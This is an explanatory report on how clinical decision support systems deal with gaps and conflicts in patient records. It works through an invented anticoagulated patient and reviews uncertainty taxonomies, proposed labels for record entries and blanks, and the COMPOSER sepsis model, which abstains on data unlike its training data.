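# How clinical decision support systems should handle missing, conflicting, outdated and pending information

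## How a patient record can mislead a decision support system

A clinical decision support system is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician a warning, prediction or recommendation. Most of the data come from the electronic health record, which stores the patient's notes, lists, orders and test results. These systems date from the 1970s, when they were slow to use, poorly connected to other hospital software and mostly limited to universities. Today they usually run inside the record while a clinician prescribes a drug or orders a test. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 40% of US hospitals had an advanced version in 2017.

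A decision support system that takes its data from the patient record saves the clinician a lot of typing, but any errors or gaps in the record can affect its advice. A doctor who finds the medication list blank can phone someone to ask what the patient takes, whereas the software handles the blank however it was designed to, and sometimes its designers made no specific provision for missing data.

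### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of decision support system runs on fixed rules, such as "IF the patient takes drug A and the doctor orders drug B, THEN show a warning." When an input is missing, the IF part is not true, so nothing happens. Sutton and colleagues describe a rule that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, since those patients catch certain infections more easily. The rule relied on an entry in the patient's problem list, but 71% of patients whose record contained the word "splenectomy" had no such entry. The rule could not fire for them, and doctors could not tell whether the lack of a reminder meant that no vaccine was due. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* notes that alerts that fire too rarely can escape detection for long periods, as one would expect, since people are unlikely to report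 an alert they never saw.

The second kind is statistical. It learns from past patients how measurements relate to an outcome, then calculates the current patient's risk. The calculation usually needs a number for every measurement. If creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail) is missing, the software may fill in the average of earlier patients, a normal value, or the patient's last measurement. Statisticians call this imputation. Some models can accept "not measured" as an input, but when software imputes a value without showing it, a clinician can't tell whether a 4% risk is based on a blood test or a guess. Pissarra and Souza (2026), in *Generated Context versus Governed State*, argue that systems should show unmeasured values as unmeasured and not treat them as normal. The paper reports no results and comes from a company that builds such systems, though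 this point seems hard to dispute.

The newest kind of decision support system uses a large language model, which can read the free-text notes that most older systems ignore and answer in prose. Duke University's health system runs one called Scout, which answers questions about a single patient and attaches a citation to each claim. Over eleven months, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record*). Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, so it is a borderline case under the definition above, but a doctor who asks it which drugs a patient takes will presumably act on the answer.

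By default, a language model keeps writing even when evidence is missing. Testing at Duke in May 2026 exposed a rare fault in which the component that fetches evidence could break down partway through a task. The software checked for evidence only once, and too early, so in principle the model could have written a final answer without any. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every new release. A less noticeable form of the same failure can occur without a breakdown, as when a summary reads "no known allergies" although nobody asked the patient about allergies.

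### What the record contains and who looks after it

Notes are the running account that clinicians write at each visit, and each clinician is responsible for their own. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, estimates that about 80% of the data in a record is unstructured, which includes notes, images and sensor readings. Clinicians can express doubt in notes with words such as "probably" or "query", but they can't in coded fields, where no diagnostic code exists for "I don't know". Notes also contain a lot of old text because busy physicians paste in the previous note and change a few words. *Whom Should We Regard as Responsible for Health Record Inaccuracies* (Akgün and Feder, 2025) cites a survey in which 21% of 22,889 patients who had read their notes reported a mistake, and 42% of those patients called it serious.

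The problem list should show the patient's current conditions in coded form, and many decision support rules depend on it. In *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care*, Nair, Bekker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 103 studies, which variously assigned responsibility for the list to the family doctor, the care team or a "most responsible provider". They report that 30% to 50% of relevant chronic conditions never reach the list, while others stay on it long after they have resolved. These errors may also affect trials of decision support. *Applying STOPP Guidelines in Primary Care Through Electronic Medical Record Decision Support* tested 40 rules against risky prescribing and found no significant effect. The software detected fewer risky prescriptions than expected, which the report links to how practices used the coded problems and prescriptions that the rules relied on.

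The medication list may not show what the patient takes. Sutton and colleagues found that some sites build it from what pharmacies dispensed and others from what doctors ordered. *Discrepancies in Electronic Medical Prescriptions Found in a Hospital Emergency Department* found that the electronic list matched actual use for only 35.5% of patients. These patients' family doctors were responsible for keeping the lists current, but specialists also had to enter their own changes. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* explains that data passed only from the clinic's record to the pharmacy register, and only with a new prescription. If a doctor changed a dose without issuing one, the register kept the old dose.

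Any clinician who hears of a reaction can usually add it to the allergy list, but no one is specifically responsible for removing entries. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a clinician at a Boston hospital described acetaminophen allergy warnings for patients who had taken the drug six times during their last stay.

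An order records what a clinician requested. The laboratory or imaging department files the results, and the clinician who ordered the test normally has to read them. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, a study of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes orders that stayed active in one part of the record after staff had deactivated them in another. It also describes a clinician missing an abnormal result that had no flag because the test had no cutoff on file.

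### One patient, four defects

Take an invented patient, Mrs. Halloran, who is 76 and has an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in her heart. She takes a blood thinner to prevent a stroke. On a Friday afternoon she visits a walk-in clinic with a urinary infection, and the doctor begins to prescribe trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin, an older blood thinner. Doctors steer warfarin by a blood test, the international normalized ratio (INR), which rises as the blood clots more slowly; the usual target is 2 to 3. The clinic's decision support system has these entries to work with:

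| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hospital discharge letter, three weeks old | Warfarin stopped; apixaban (a newer blood thinner) started |
| Family doctor's medication list | Warfarin, renewed ten days ago; no apixaban |
| Non-prescription medicines | Blank |
| Current kidney function | Normal, from a test 14 months ago |
| Latest INR | 2.4, five weeks old |
| Open orders | INR sample taken this morning, no result yet |

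Information is missing when the system lacks a fact the decision needs, whatever the reason. Mrs. Halloran takes a daily aspirin that she buys at the supermarket, and nobody has asked her about it. Taking aspirin with either blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding. A system that treats the blank as "none" will understate that risk, and she could have a stomach bleed that one question might have prevented. *Assessing accuracy of an electronic provincial medication repository*, an audit of one province's medication record, found that aspirin products were the most frequent omission, with 311 cases.

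Conflicting information means two or more entries that cannot all be true of the patient at the same time. Here the hospital's letter and the family doctor's list disagree about which drug she is on. If the software reads only the letter, it gives no warning about warfarin and the antibiotic; should she in fact still be taking warfarin, her INR may climb until she bleeds. If it reads only the list, it warns about a drug she may have given up. Merging the two produces a patient on two blood thinners, and a doctor who cancels the wrong one could leave her with none, and so exposed to a stroke. (She may really be swallowing both. Patients who come home with a new box and still have the old one sometimes do.)

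An outdated entry was once true and is still shown as current. The patient's last kidney test, 14 months ago, was normal. If her kidney function has declined since, the system will infer that ordinary doses are safe when both the antibiotic and apixaban could build up in her body. Pissarra and Souza use a kidney result of the same age in their example of a patient who needs a scan with contrast dye. They want the software to report that kidney function is unknown, give the last value and its date, and say that a quick blood test would settle the question.

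Pending information is a requested result or report that is not yet available or final. This morning's INR test is still at the laboratory. A system that falls back on the last result, 2.4, will treat her INR as within the target range. If the new result is 5.6, the antibiotic would push an already dangerous value higher, and the result would arrive after she had gone home. Warfarin makes this worse because the result can change the treatment. Nurses in *Controlling the Uncontrollable*, a study of home care, explained that a new dose can apply from the day of the test, so the medication list can go out of date as soon as the result arrives.

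The four defects overlap. The family doctor's warfarin entry may be outdated, or it may record a deliberate return to the older drug, and no one can tell which without first resolving the conflict. The INR order is only weak evidence that she takes warfarin, since a standing order from the spring would still lead to blood samples after she had stopped the drug.

### Four things a system can do instead of guessing

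The system can ask someone who may have the fact. Here it could prompt the doctor to find out which blood thinner Mrs. Halloran took this morning and whether she takes anything without a prescription. A rule can also trigger this kind of prompt. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* describes one at the University of Illinois that alerted doctors when they ordered certain drugs for a patient with no matching condition on the problem list. It offered likely diagnoses, and the doctor could add one, ignore the prompt or cancel the order. Questions take up clinicians' limited attention. Khan and Schnipper cite earlier research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of interruptive alerts.

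Abstaining means giving no prediction or recommendation. An abstaining system would not calculate a bleeding risk for Mrs. Halloran and, if well designed, would show why. A rule that fails to fire because a field is blank also produces no output, but it gives no sign that anything is wrong.

Escalating means passing a case to a human with an urgency that fits the risk. If the INR of 5.6 arrives at seven on Friday evening, a message in the walk-in doctor's inbox will go unread until Monday. The system needs to reach whoever is on call that night, and that person needs the patient's telephone number.

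A system defers when it leaves the decision to the clinician, whether or not it has made a recommendation. In Mrs. Halloran's case, it might show the letter beside the medication list, suggest an antibiotic that interferes less with warfarin, and let the doctor choose. Deferring does not resolve the uncertainty about which medicines she is actually taking.

The sensible response depends partly on the kind of uncertainty. More data or a better model could reduce epistemic uncertainty. For example, Mrs. Halloran could bring in her pill boxes to help show which pills she takes. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the data are complete, because outcomes vary. Two patients with identical and perfect records can take the same drug at the same dose, and only one of them bleeds.

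All four responses rely on a person at some point, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Sutton and colleagues warn that people may also assume an order needs no further checking once software has checked it.

### Checking entries against other entries

A walk-in doctor can ask to see a patient's pill boxes, but the software can check an entry only against other entries. Even the patient's answer becomes another entry once someone types it in. When sources disagree, the software would need an entry with the authority to settle what is true.

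Simple rules for choosing between conflicting entries work poorly. Preferring the newest entry would select the warfarin renewal, which may have come from a practice that never opened the hospital's letter. Pissarra and Souza give a similar example, in which a clinic unaware of a hospital stay is the last to update its list. Counting entries is no better when clinicians copy notes forward, because nine mentions of warfarin may be one observation and eight copies. Relying on the official medication list is also a problem, because the emergency department study found no single, corroborated source for all of a patient's medicines. Even a mark showing that a clinician has reviewed a list is little assurance. In a study of 362,436 patients included by Nair and colleagues, lists with that mark were no shorter and had no fewer duplicates.

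Citations don't solve the problem either. In a trial of Scout, reviewers checked 187 of its claims and found no fabricated content. That is good evidence that Scout reports the record faithfully, but a faithful report of the family doctor's list would still show Mrs. Halloran as taking warfarin. *Medi-Gemma* (2026), which describes a wound-care prototype that feeds a language model the latest structured data about a patient, acknowledges that missing or outdated documentation can still undermine the prototype's reasoning.

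Clinicians can judge an entry somewhat better by asking where it came from. Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation* that a physician may judge a test partly by who performed it, whereas an algorithm needs inputs it can quantify. Nobody has a figure for the probability that this particular discharge letter is right. Software can at least display an entry's provenance (who or what produced it, when, and from which source). If the warfarin renewal was an automatic repeat and a hospital pharmacist had written the letter after sitting down with Mrs. Halloran, most doctors would lean towards the letter but still want to see the boxes.

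## Classifying what a record does not say

Provenance helps a doctor weigh an entry, but a blank has no author, date or source. The empty line under non-prescription medicines could mean that Mrs. Halloran takes none, that a nurse asked but forgot to type the answer, or that nobody asked. Researchers have proposed several ways to classify such gaps. Some cover uncertainty in medicine generally, while others label the entries and blanks in a record, which is closer to what a program can use.

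### Sources, issues and people

Han, Klein and Arora (2011), in *Varieties of uncertainty in health care*, observed that "uncertainty" had many meanings in health care and no unified concept behind it. Their taxonomy sorts each doubt along three dimensions:

- **Source:** probability (the event may or may not happen), ambiguity (the probability itself is imprecise) or complexity (the outcome depends on many factors, often unknown).
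- **Issue:** scientific (such as a diagnosis or treatment), practical (how the care system works) or personal (someone's relationships and values).
- **Locus:** the person who is uncertain, whether patient, clinician or both.

Mrs. Halloran's risk of bleeding on apixaban is easy to classify. The issue is scientific, the source is probability, and the locus is both her and her doctor, since both are uncertain. Which blood thinner she takes now is harder to classify. The issue is practical, since two offices' paperwork disagrees, but none of the three sources fits well, because the answer is neither random nor complicated and she could probably find it by checking the pills in her kitchen cupboard. Locus is the useful dimension here, because the doctor doesn't know which pills she takes and she probably does, so the doctor should ask her.

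This taxonomy covers only patients and clinicians, however, so it has no category for cases where a decision support system lacks a fact that the doctor heard a minute ago.

*A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents* points out that Han and colleagues' taxonomy is a conceptual framework not derived from data, though it still calls the framework useful. Pomare and colleagues compared the taxonomy with 94 articles about healthcare providers' uncertainty. According to *Navigating the uncertainty*, they wanted to add systems uncertainty and ethical uncertainty, and they objected that the taxonomy implies separate kinds of uncertainty when real ones overlap. Mrs. Halloran's case supports this objection, because the practical confusion over her pills makes the scientific question of her bleeding risk harder to answer.

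### Questions that a conversation can settle

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort uncertainty by what would resolve it. They train chatbots to answer health questions as physicians prefer, using 119 principles they distilled from criteria that physicians had checked. Which principles apply depends partly on which of three classes the question belongs to. A question has sufficient information if it includes the details needed for safe guidance. Its uncertainty is reducible if follow-up questions could supply the missing details, and irreducible if resolving it requires an examination, measurement, test or in-person assessment.

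Unlike Han's taxonomy, these classes lead directly to an action. If Mrs. Halloran typed her question into such a chatbot, it should ask whether she takes aspirin, but it should not try to work out her kidney function through conversation. For irreducible cases, one of the principles is that the chatbot should state its limits, avoid definitive diagnoses and doses, and suggest a low-risk way to find out more.

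Lyu and colleagues use "irreducible" to mean only that a conversation can't reduce the uncertainty. A blood test could settle the state of Mrs. Halloran's kidneys the same day, so her doctor's uncertainty is epistemic in the ordinary sense. Lyu and colleagues' scheme has no separate class for aleatoric uncertainty. A designer who took "irreducible" to mean aleatoric might build a system that stops when it should order a test.

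The classes also describe a whole question, whereas a record can have several kinds of gaps at once. The performance figures don't show how much the classes help. One model's score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, rose from 15.0% to 33.4% after training that used all 119 principles together, but only 8 of those principles concern uncertainty.

### Labels for entries and for blanks

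Pissarra and Souza propose that software label each assertion in a patient's record. Their scheme is untested, and both work for MyndwareMed, which sells this kind of infrastructure.

One label, the epistemic origin, records how the assertion came about: observed, reported, inferred, predicted, simulated, guideline-derived or unknown. Mrs. Halloran's INR of 2.4 is observed, while her aspirin use is reported if she tells the doctor about it. A conclusion can be no stronger than the evidence it rests on, and software may never relabel a prediction as an observation. Otherwise, one program could predict that a patient has diabetes and write the prediction into the problem list, where the next program could read it as a diagnosis.

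Another label, the assertion status, records how the assertion stands against the other evidence:

| Status | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | Other evidence agrees with it |
| Contradicted | Other evidence disagrees with it |
| Superseded | Later evidence has replaced it |
| Unresolved conflict | Evidence disagrees and nobody has settled the matter |
| Retracted | Someone has withdrawn it |

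The distinction between "contradicted" and "unresolved conflict" is unclear. In their contrast-dye example, Pissarra and Souza mark a disagreement about a diabetes drug as "contradicted-open", which seems to combine the two. For Mrs. Halloran's warfarin, "unresolved conflict" seems right until she shows her pill boxes. If they contain only apixaban, the warfarin entry becomes "superseded" and stays in the history.

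Pissarra and Souza distinguish between information that is unknown, negative, not measured, not documented and unavailable. In their allergy example, four different facts can all appear on a doctor's screen as "no known allergies". They say only that the four facts justify different actions, so the last column below is this report's own illustration, for a doctor about to prescribe penicillin.

| What happened | Label | What the doctor might do |
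|---|---|---|
| Nobody asked about allergies | Not documented | Ask |
| The patient said she had none | Negative, reported | Prescribe as usual |
| An allergy test was negative | Negative, observed | Prescribe, and perhaps remove an old allergy entry |
| The allergy list is in another hospital's system, which the software can't open | Unavailable | Ask the patient and phone the hospital |

Two of these four facts are negatives that differ only in origin, so the scheme needs both kinds of label to tell all four apart. Pissarra and Souza suggest that software could then refuse an action that requires an observed negative when the record has only a blank. That would make sense for a few dangerous drugs, but as a general rule for penicillin it would stop most prescribing, because most patients have never had an allergy test and what they report is the best evidence available.

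A clinician may have asked about an item that is "not documented" and written the answer elsewhere, so Pissarra and Souza's gloss of the term, "nothing was asked", does not always hold. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* audited 79 patients with no documented allergy. Drug charts recorded the absence of allergies for 78 of them, but clinical notes did so for only 19. Someone who read only the notes would have found no allergy status for 60 patients, although nearly all of them had a clear negative on the drug chart.

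A patient whose lactate is "not measured" still has some level of lactate (an acid that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen). But as *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) explains, a test that was never done has no result to recover, unlike a test whose result was lost. Standard missing-data theory covers lost results. Analysts often enter a number such as −1 for patients without a test, and that number then reflects the doctor's decision not to order one. A model trained on it may learn as much about doctors' ordering habits as about patients' lactate levels.

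The list has no label for pending information. Mrs. Halloran's INR sample is already at the laboratory, so "not measured" is wrong. "Unavailable" doesn't fit either, because Pissarra and Souza use it for records that exist somewhere the system can't reach. A sixth label would be easy to add because laboratory results already carry status codes such as "preliminary" and "final".

### What current systems can express

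Existing data standards preserve some of these distinctions. Record systems commonly exchange data in FHIR, a format maintained by the standards organisation HL7. In Oracle's FHIR interface, according to its *allergy intolerance* documentation, "no known allergies" has its own code, while an empty reply means "not asked". A program therefore has to treat an empty reply as meaningful and verify that the request went to the right place.

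Empty allergy sections are common enough to matter. Cojocariu and colleagues, in *Abstracts from the Food Allergy and Anaphylaxis Meeting 2016* (2017), reviewed 1,408 patient histories at health centres in Pamplona and found 824 that recorded no known allergies and 275 with no allergy record at all. A program that read an empty section as "no known allergies" would report this for 275 people whose records don't support it.

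A coded negative can also be unclear. According to *FHIR 11101*, an entry in HL7's issue tracker, an older draft of FHIR offered three ways to report "no known allergies". In published examples, HL7's *International Patient Access* gives a sample patient's "no known allergies" the status "confirmed", while a sample from the Australian Digital Health Agency gives the same finding the status "unconfirmed", although the visit note reads "Patient has no allergies". A program cannot tell from either status whether the patient answered a question or took a test.

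### Contradictions that stay open

Pissarra and Souza reject the goal of a contradiction-free record because clinical evidence is often legitimately contradictory: doctors disagree, tests disagree, and paperwork lags behind events. A system could guarantee a consistent record only by choosing one version over the others. They propose "managed consistency", in which the software detects contradictions, keeps the evidence on each side, and never silently merges incompatible entries. A conflict stays visibly unresolved until new evidence or a person resolves it.

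In one example, clinicians copied a diagnosis forward for two years after the patch on the patient's lung had cleared. The software would keep the diagnosis but mark it as superseded, so that an auditor could see how long it had stayed in the record and which report replaced it. For Mrs. Halloran, the software would show the conflict between the letter and the medication list as unresolved.

The weak point is relying on a person to resolve each conflict. Problem lists and allergy lists already accumulate entries that nobody removes. A patient with a long history might have dozens of open conflicts, most of them harmless, and a doctor who sees all of them at every visit will soon stop reading them. Someone would have to decide which ones deserve attention.

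Detecting conflicts also depends on people using words in the same way. *Imprecise Meanings as a Cause of Uncertainty in Medical Knowledge-Based Systems* (Henkind, 2013), which dates from the 1980s, reports more than a dozen definitions of pulsus paradoxus in the medical literature. Pulsus paradoxus is a drop in blood pressure as the patient breathes in, and it can be a sign of tamponade, in which fluid presses on the heart. Suppose one doctor requires a drop of 10 mm Hg and another requires 13. If a patient's pressure drops by 12, the first doctor enters "present" and the second enters "absent". A program that relies on the entry would reach opposite conclusions about tamponade depending on which doctor made it, and a conflict detector would flag a contradiction even though the doctors agree on the measurement.

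Henkind mainly recommends that the system ask for the number and show the definition beside the question. This helps, although doctors may still disagree about which pressure to measure. Getting everyone to agree on one definition is hard. Two American heart associations had published a standard definition, but none of the more than sixty papers his team surveyed used it. He also warned that defining every term in a large system could take an enormous amount of development time.

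### One belief, two dates

If evidence conflicts, a system needs some way to represent what it currently thinks. Pissarra and Souza separate the evidence from the belief that the system forms on the basis of it, and they write the belief as a probability:

$$b_\tau(x_t) = P(X_t = x \mid E^{\text{aware}}_{\le \tau},\, A^{\text{aware}}_{\le \tau})$$

Here $x_t$ is the patient's true condition at time $t$, which is never completely known, and $\tau$ is the time when someone asks for the system's estimate. $E$ is all the evidence the system had by then, and $A$ is all the care actions it had on record, such as prescriptions and orders. The formula gives the probability that the patient was in a certain condition at $t$, given only the information the system had at $\tau$.

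Information that arrives late can change a system's estimate for an earlier date, so the estimate depends on both the date it describes and the date it is made. Suppose a hospital switches a man from warfarin to apixaban on 10 January, and the discharge summary reaches his family doctor's system on 9 February. On 20 January, the system has only a warfarin prescription and might put the chance that he was taking warfarin on 15 January at 95%. On 10 February, with the summary on file, it might put the chance for that same day at 10%. These percentages are invented, and Pissarra and Souza leave open how a system should calculate them.

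The distinction matters if the man was harmed on 25 January and somebody investigates. With only one date per entry, the record would list the switch to apixaban under 10 January, and the system would appear to have ignored it. To prevent this, Pissarra and Souza want four timestamps on each piece of evidence: when the event happened, when someone documented it, when the document entered the system, and when the system first took the evidence into account in its belief.

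Developers who build prediction models from old records face the same problem. If they sort entries by event date, a model can learn from a discharge summary that no doctor had seen yet, and it will perform better in testing than on a ward. The timestamps would help with this even without calculated beliefs. By August 2026, MyndwareMed had the evidence store in use but was still building the belief layer.

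### Relabelling observed findings as missing

Das, Sil and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning*, tested what happens when a program loses such distinctions. Their system compares patients with a knowledge graph, a network that links findings to diseases, and then recommends actions from a fixed list. It keeps three facts about each finding apart:

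- **Availability:** whether the patient's data contain any value for it.
- **Coverage:** how much of the finding the data represent, from 0 to 1. A finding above 0 and below 1 is "partial".
- **Activation:** how closely the patient's value matches the pattern for the disease, from 0 to 1.

A white cell count that does not fit dengue fever at all has an activation of zero, but someone still measured it. In the experiment, the researchers grouped these categories together, treating a finding as missing if it was unobserved, had zero activation, had zero coverage or was only partial. The disease scores and the rules stayed the same.

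Both versions ran on 30 patient records, comparing each with dengue, malaria and influenza, for a total of 90 comparisons. The recommendations changed in 20 of them. The collapsed version added 30 recommendations: ten for drinking fluids, ten for rest, five for a dengue test and five for an influenza test. It removed ten, all urgent reviews for warning signs of dengue.

The cause was hemoconcentration, a thickening of the blood that can mean plasma is leaking from the vessels. In ten dengue comparisons, the data represented this finding only partially. The full system still counted it as observed, and its activation was high enough (at least 0.50) to trigger an urgent review. After the relabelling, the rules no longer registered the warning sign, so the program applied its rule for patients with sparse data, which recommends fluids, rest and an ordinary clinician review. The extra tests arose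 in the same way, because the program now counted partial evidence from a test as no test.

The researchers also tried a milder change, dropping the word "partial" but keeping the underlying numbers. All 90 reports changed, but none of the recommendations did. Labels evidently matter most when a rule depends on them, so a developer who checks only the wording of the reports could miss the dangerous change.

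The experiment was a deliberate stress test that covered only 30 records and one set of rules, and Das and colleagues claim no clinical validity. Nobody checked whether the ten patients needed an urgent review, or even whether they had dengue, since the program compared every record with all three diseases. The result does show how data that look incomplete can make a sick patient appear less urgent.

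Even this system labeled some findings inconsistently. In the full data on 11,289 patients, 12,117 rows (under 1%) marked a finding as observed in one place and as "missing" or something similar in another. The researchers traced all of these rows to five recurring mismatches. Their own rules use the correct field, but they acknowledge that they can't vouch for other software that takes the word "missing" literally.

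### Who would fill in the labels

Clinicians don't reliably complete the fields they already have. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* explains that most records make the details of an allergic reaction optional, and it cites studies in which 30% to 50% of allergy entries lacked the information needed to judge the risk. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, a study of 223 patients, found that the hospital system listed severity as unknown in 91% of cases, although 97.3% of the records included recommendations and contraindications. Perhaps clinicians record only what a colleague will act on.

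*Approaches to Recording Drug Allergies in Electronic Health Records*, which drew on 21 interviews, observations in four general practices and an expert group, found that health professionals widely accepted the need to record allergies accurately, but that the process was not standardised. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* also found no agreement on what to record about the presence or absence of an allergy.

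Asking the same people to choose among seven origins, five statuses and five kinds of absence for every entry would almost certainly fail, because a doctor with a ten-minute appointment would not have time. Nobody seems to have measured how long it would take.

Software could fill in many of the labels. A program can check whether its request failed, whether an order for a test exists and when a document arrived. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarises records, proposes that the program mark each part of the record as queried, unavailable, empty or errored. This adds no work for the clinician. A language model can also sort what is already in the notes. The instructions in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) have a model answer "yes", "no" or "not documented" for features such as kidney injury or living alone, and they forbid it to answer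 "no" when the note doesn't mention the feature. No program can determine whether somebody asked a question but never wrote down the answer.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested a way to limit how often a system has to ask the clinician for information. A language model reads an emergency department note and marks each input to a risk score as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculates the highest and lowest scores still possible and asks only about unknowns that could change the patient's risk category.

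In the HEART score for chest pain, for example, 0 to 3 points means low risk and 4 to 6 means moderate. A patient has 2 points so far, and the result for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, is missing. Troponin can add up to 2 points, so the total could be anything from 2 to 4. Because the missing result could change the risk category, the system prompts the doctor for it. If the patient had 0 points, the total could reach only 2 and the risk would be low either way, so the system would not prompt the doctor.

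On 1,200 synthetic cases with a simulated clinician, this selective method needed 0.92 questions per case, compared with 1.78 for asking about every blank. Both methods put 99.4% of cases in the right risk category. Treating blanks as normal needed only 0.21 questions per case, but it put 8.5% of patients in a risk category that was too low, compared with 0.1% for the selective method.

When the simulated clinician sometimes answered wrongly or didn't know, treating blanks as normal gave slightly better overall accuracy than asking about them more often, 88.0% against 87.0%. This is because the study counted every abstention as an error, and a system that treats blanks as normal rarely asks questions, so it rarely has to abstain. It still underrated the risk for 8.4% of patients, against 0.3% for the system that asked more often.

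These rates would differ in a real emergency department because a language model wrote the notes and Vera Zúñiga designed half the cases to lack enough information to determine the category. Reports of real cases are often incomplete too. Among 584 published reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the risk category, and for the HEART score the figure was 13%.

The method needs only to distinguish "no" from "unknown", which may be enough for deciding whether to trust a score. The finer labels help when the doctor wants to fill the gap, because an unasked question requires a conversation, an unmeasured value a test, and an unavailable record a phone call. In Mrs. Halloran's case, the system could supply most of these labels itself, but the doctor would have to ask about the blood thinner and the aspirin, since either answer could change the prescription.

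## Missing data: a sepsis model that can decline to predict

Vera Zúñiga's method prompts the doctor for a missing value only when it could change the patient's risk category. This suits a score that a doctor calculates once. A model that recalculates every patient's risk each hour can't keep interrupting nurses for more data, so it needs another way to handle incomplete records. COMPOSER, a model developed at the University of California San Diego, gives no score when a patient's data differ too much from its training data.

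COMPOSER is a model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment works better, but no single test detects sepsis, so doctors diagnose it from vital signs, blood tests and symptoms. These data arrive irregularly, and a patient in an emergency department may have a dozen heart rate readings and no lactate result. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain how the model handles this in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*.

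### Old measurements count for less

The model takes in 40 variables. Of these, 34 are vital signs and laboratory results, and the other six are background details such as age. The software processes them every hour:

1. It sorts the measurements into one-hour bins and takes the median if a bin holds several.
2. If an hour brings no new value, it carries the last one forward. If the patient has never had the test, it fills in an average.
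3. It notes each variable's recent trend, its average over the previous 72 hours, and the time since the last measurement.
4. It multiplies each value by a weight that falls as the measurement ages.

In a slightly simplified form, the weight is

$$f(\delta,\alpha)=\frac{2}{1+e^{\alpha^2\delta/24}}$$

where $\delta$ is the number of hours since the measurement and $\alpha$ is a number that the model learns separately for each variable. A fresh result has a weight of 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, the weight falls to 0.88 after six hours and 0.54 after a day. If $\alpha$ is 2, it falls to 0.04 after a day, which would suit something that changes quickly.

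The software first rescales every variable to an average of zero, so shrinking an old value moves it towards the average. A high lactate from several days ago therefore looks much like a lactate that nobody measured.

The age of a measurement affects the prediction only through this discount. Sicker patients have more tests, so a network that could use the timing freely might learn how often one hospital's doctors order blood tests and then predict poorly at a hospital with different testing habits.

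### Comparing a patient with the training data

A small neural network then compresses the weighted values into a shorter list of numbers that summarizes the patient at that hour. COMPOSER compares this summary with two stored sets of summaries from the training data, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients. To choose these sets, the developers tried different limits on missing data and prediction error, and kept the sets that worked best when a missed case of sepsis counted for more than a false alarm.

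The comparison uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for judging whether a new case fits a collection of old ones. Each summary gets a strangeness score:

$$\eta_i=-\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(H_i,H_j)$$

Here $H_i$ is one summary and $H_j$ is each of the others in turn. The cosine is 1 when two summaries have the same pattern and falls as they diverge, so a summary that resembles few others gets a higher $\eta$. The model then calculates a p-value, the share of the $M$ stored examples that are at least as strange as the new patient:

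$$p=\frac{\#\{i:\eta_i\ge\eta_{\text{new}}\}}{M}$$

A patient fits a set if $p$ is above 0.05. COMPOSER gives a risk score if the patient fits at least one set, and otherwise returns "indeterminate".

Suppose each set holds 100 examples, and three patients arrive. Mr. Cole has one blood pressure reading and a temperature that someone typed as 73°C instead of 37°C. His similarities to the septic examples add up to 20, so his strangeness is −20. Only two of the stored examples score −20 or higher, which gives a p-value of 0.02. The same calculation for the other set, and for the other two patients, gives:

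| Invented patient | p, septic set | p, non-septic set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Abel, pneumonia, full blood tests | 0.38 | 0.02 | Risk score |
| Mr. Brandt, sprained ankle, normal readings | 0.01 | 0.55 | Risk score |
| Mr. Cole | 0.02 | 0.03 | Indeterminate |

If Mrs. Abel's data fit the septic set, they pass to another network, which calculates her risk of sepsis as a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the set doesn't mean that she has sepsis. Her risk could still be 0.5, because the conformal test detects unfamiliar data, not borderline cases. An "indeterminate" result doesn't identify the cause, which could be a typing error, too few tests or a rare disease.

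In the standard version of the method, a cut-off of 0.05 wrongly rejects about 5% of cases that come from the same source as the stored set. COMPOSER rejected more. Across more than six million hourly predictions, about 20% of those for non-septic patients and 8% of those for septic patients were indeterminate, probably partly because ordinary records are messier than the hand-picked sets. The gap was temporary for most septic patients. In a typical cohort, only 1.1% of them had every hour of the relevant period rejected.

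### Two studies of COMPOSER

Shashikumar and colleagues trained the model on San Diego data only and tested it on the records of 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at San Diego and at Emory University Hospital. Its area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing), was between 0.925 and 0.953. Most alarms were still false, and in the emergency departments only 13% to 21% were correct.

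The main claim for COMPOSER was a large drop in false alarms. In Emory's intensive care units, a simpler neural network would have produced about six false alarms an hour in a 20-bed unit, and COMPOSER less than one. This drop is hard to interpret. The simpler network lacked the age weighting as well as the conformal test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from abstaining. The share of alarms that were correct also rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. If false alarms fell by 85% and that share stayed almost the same, correct alarms should have fallen by a similar amount, yet COMPOSER caught 79% of septic hours. Perhaps the false alarm rate and the share of correct alarms were calculated differently.

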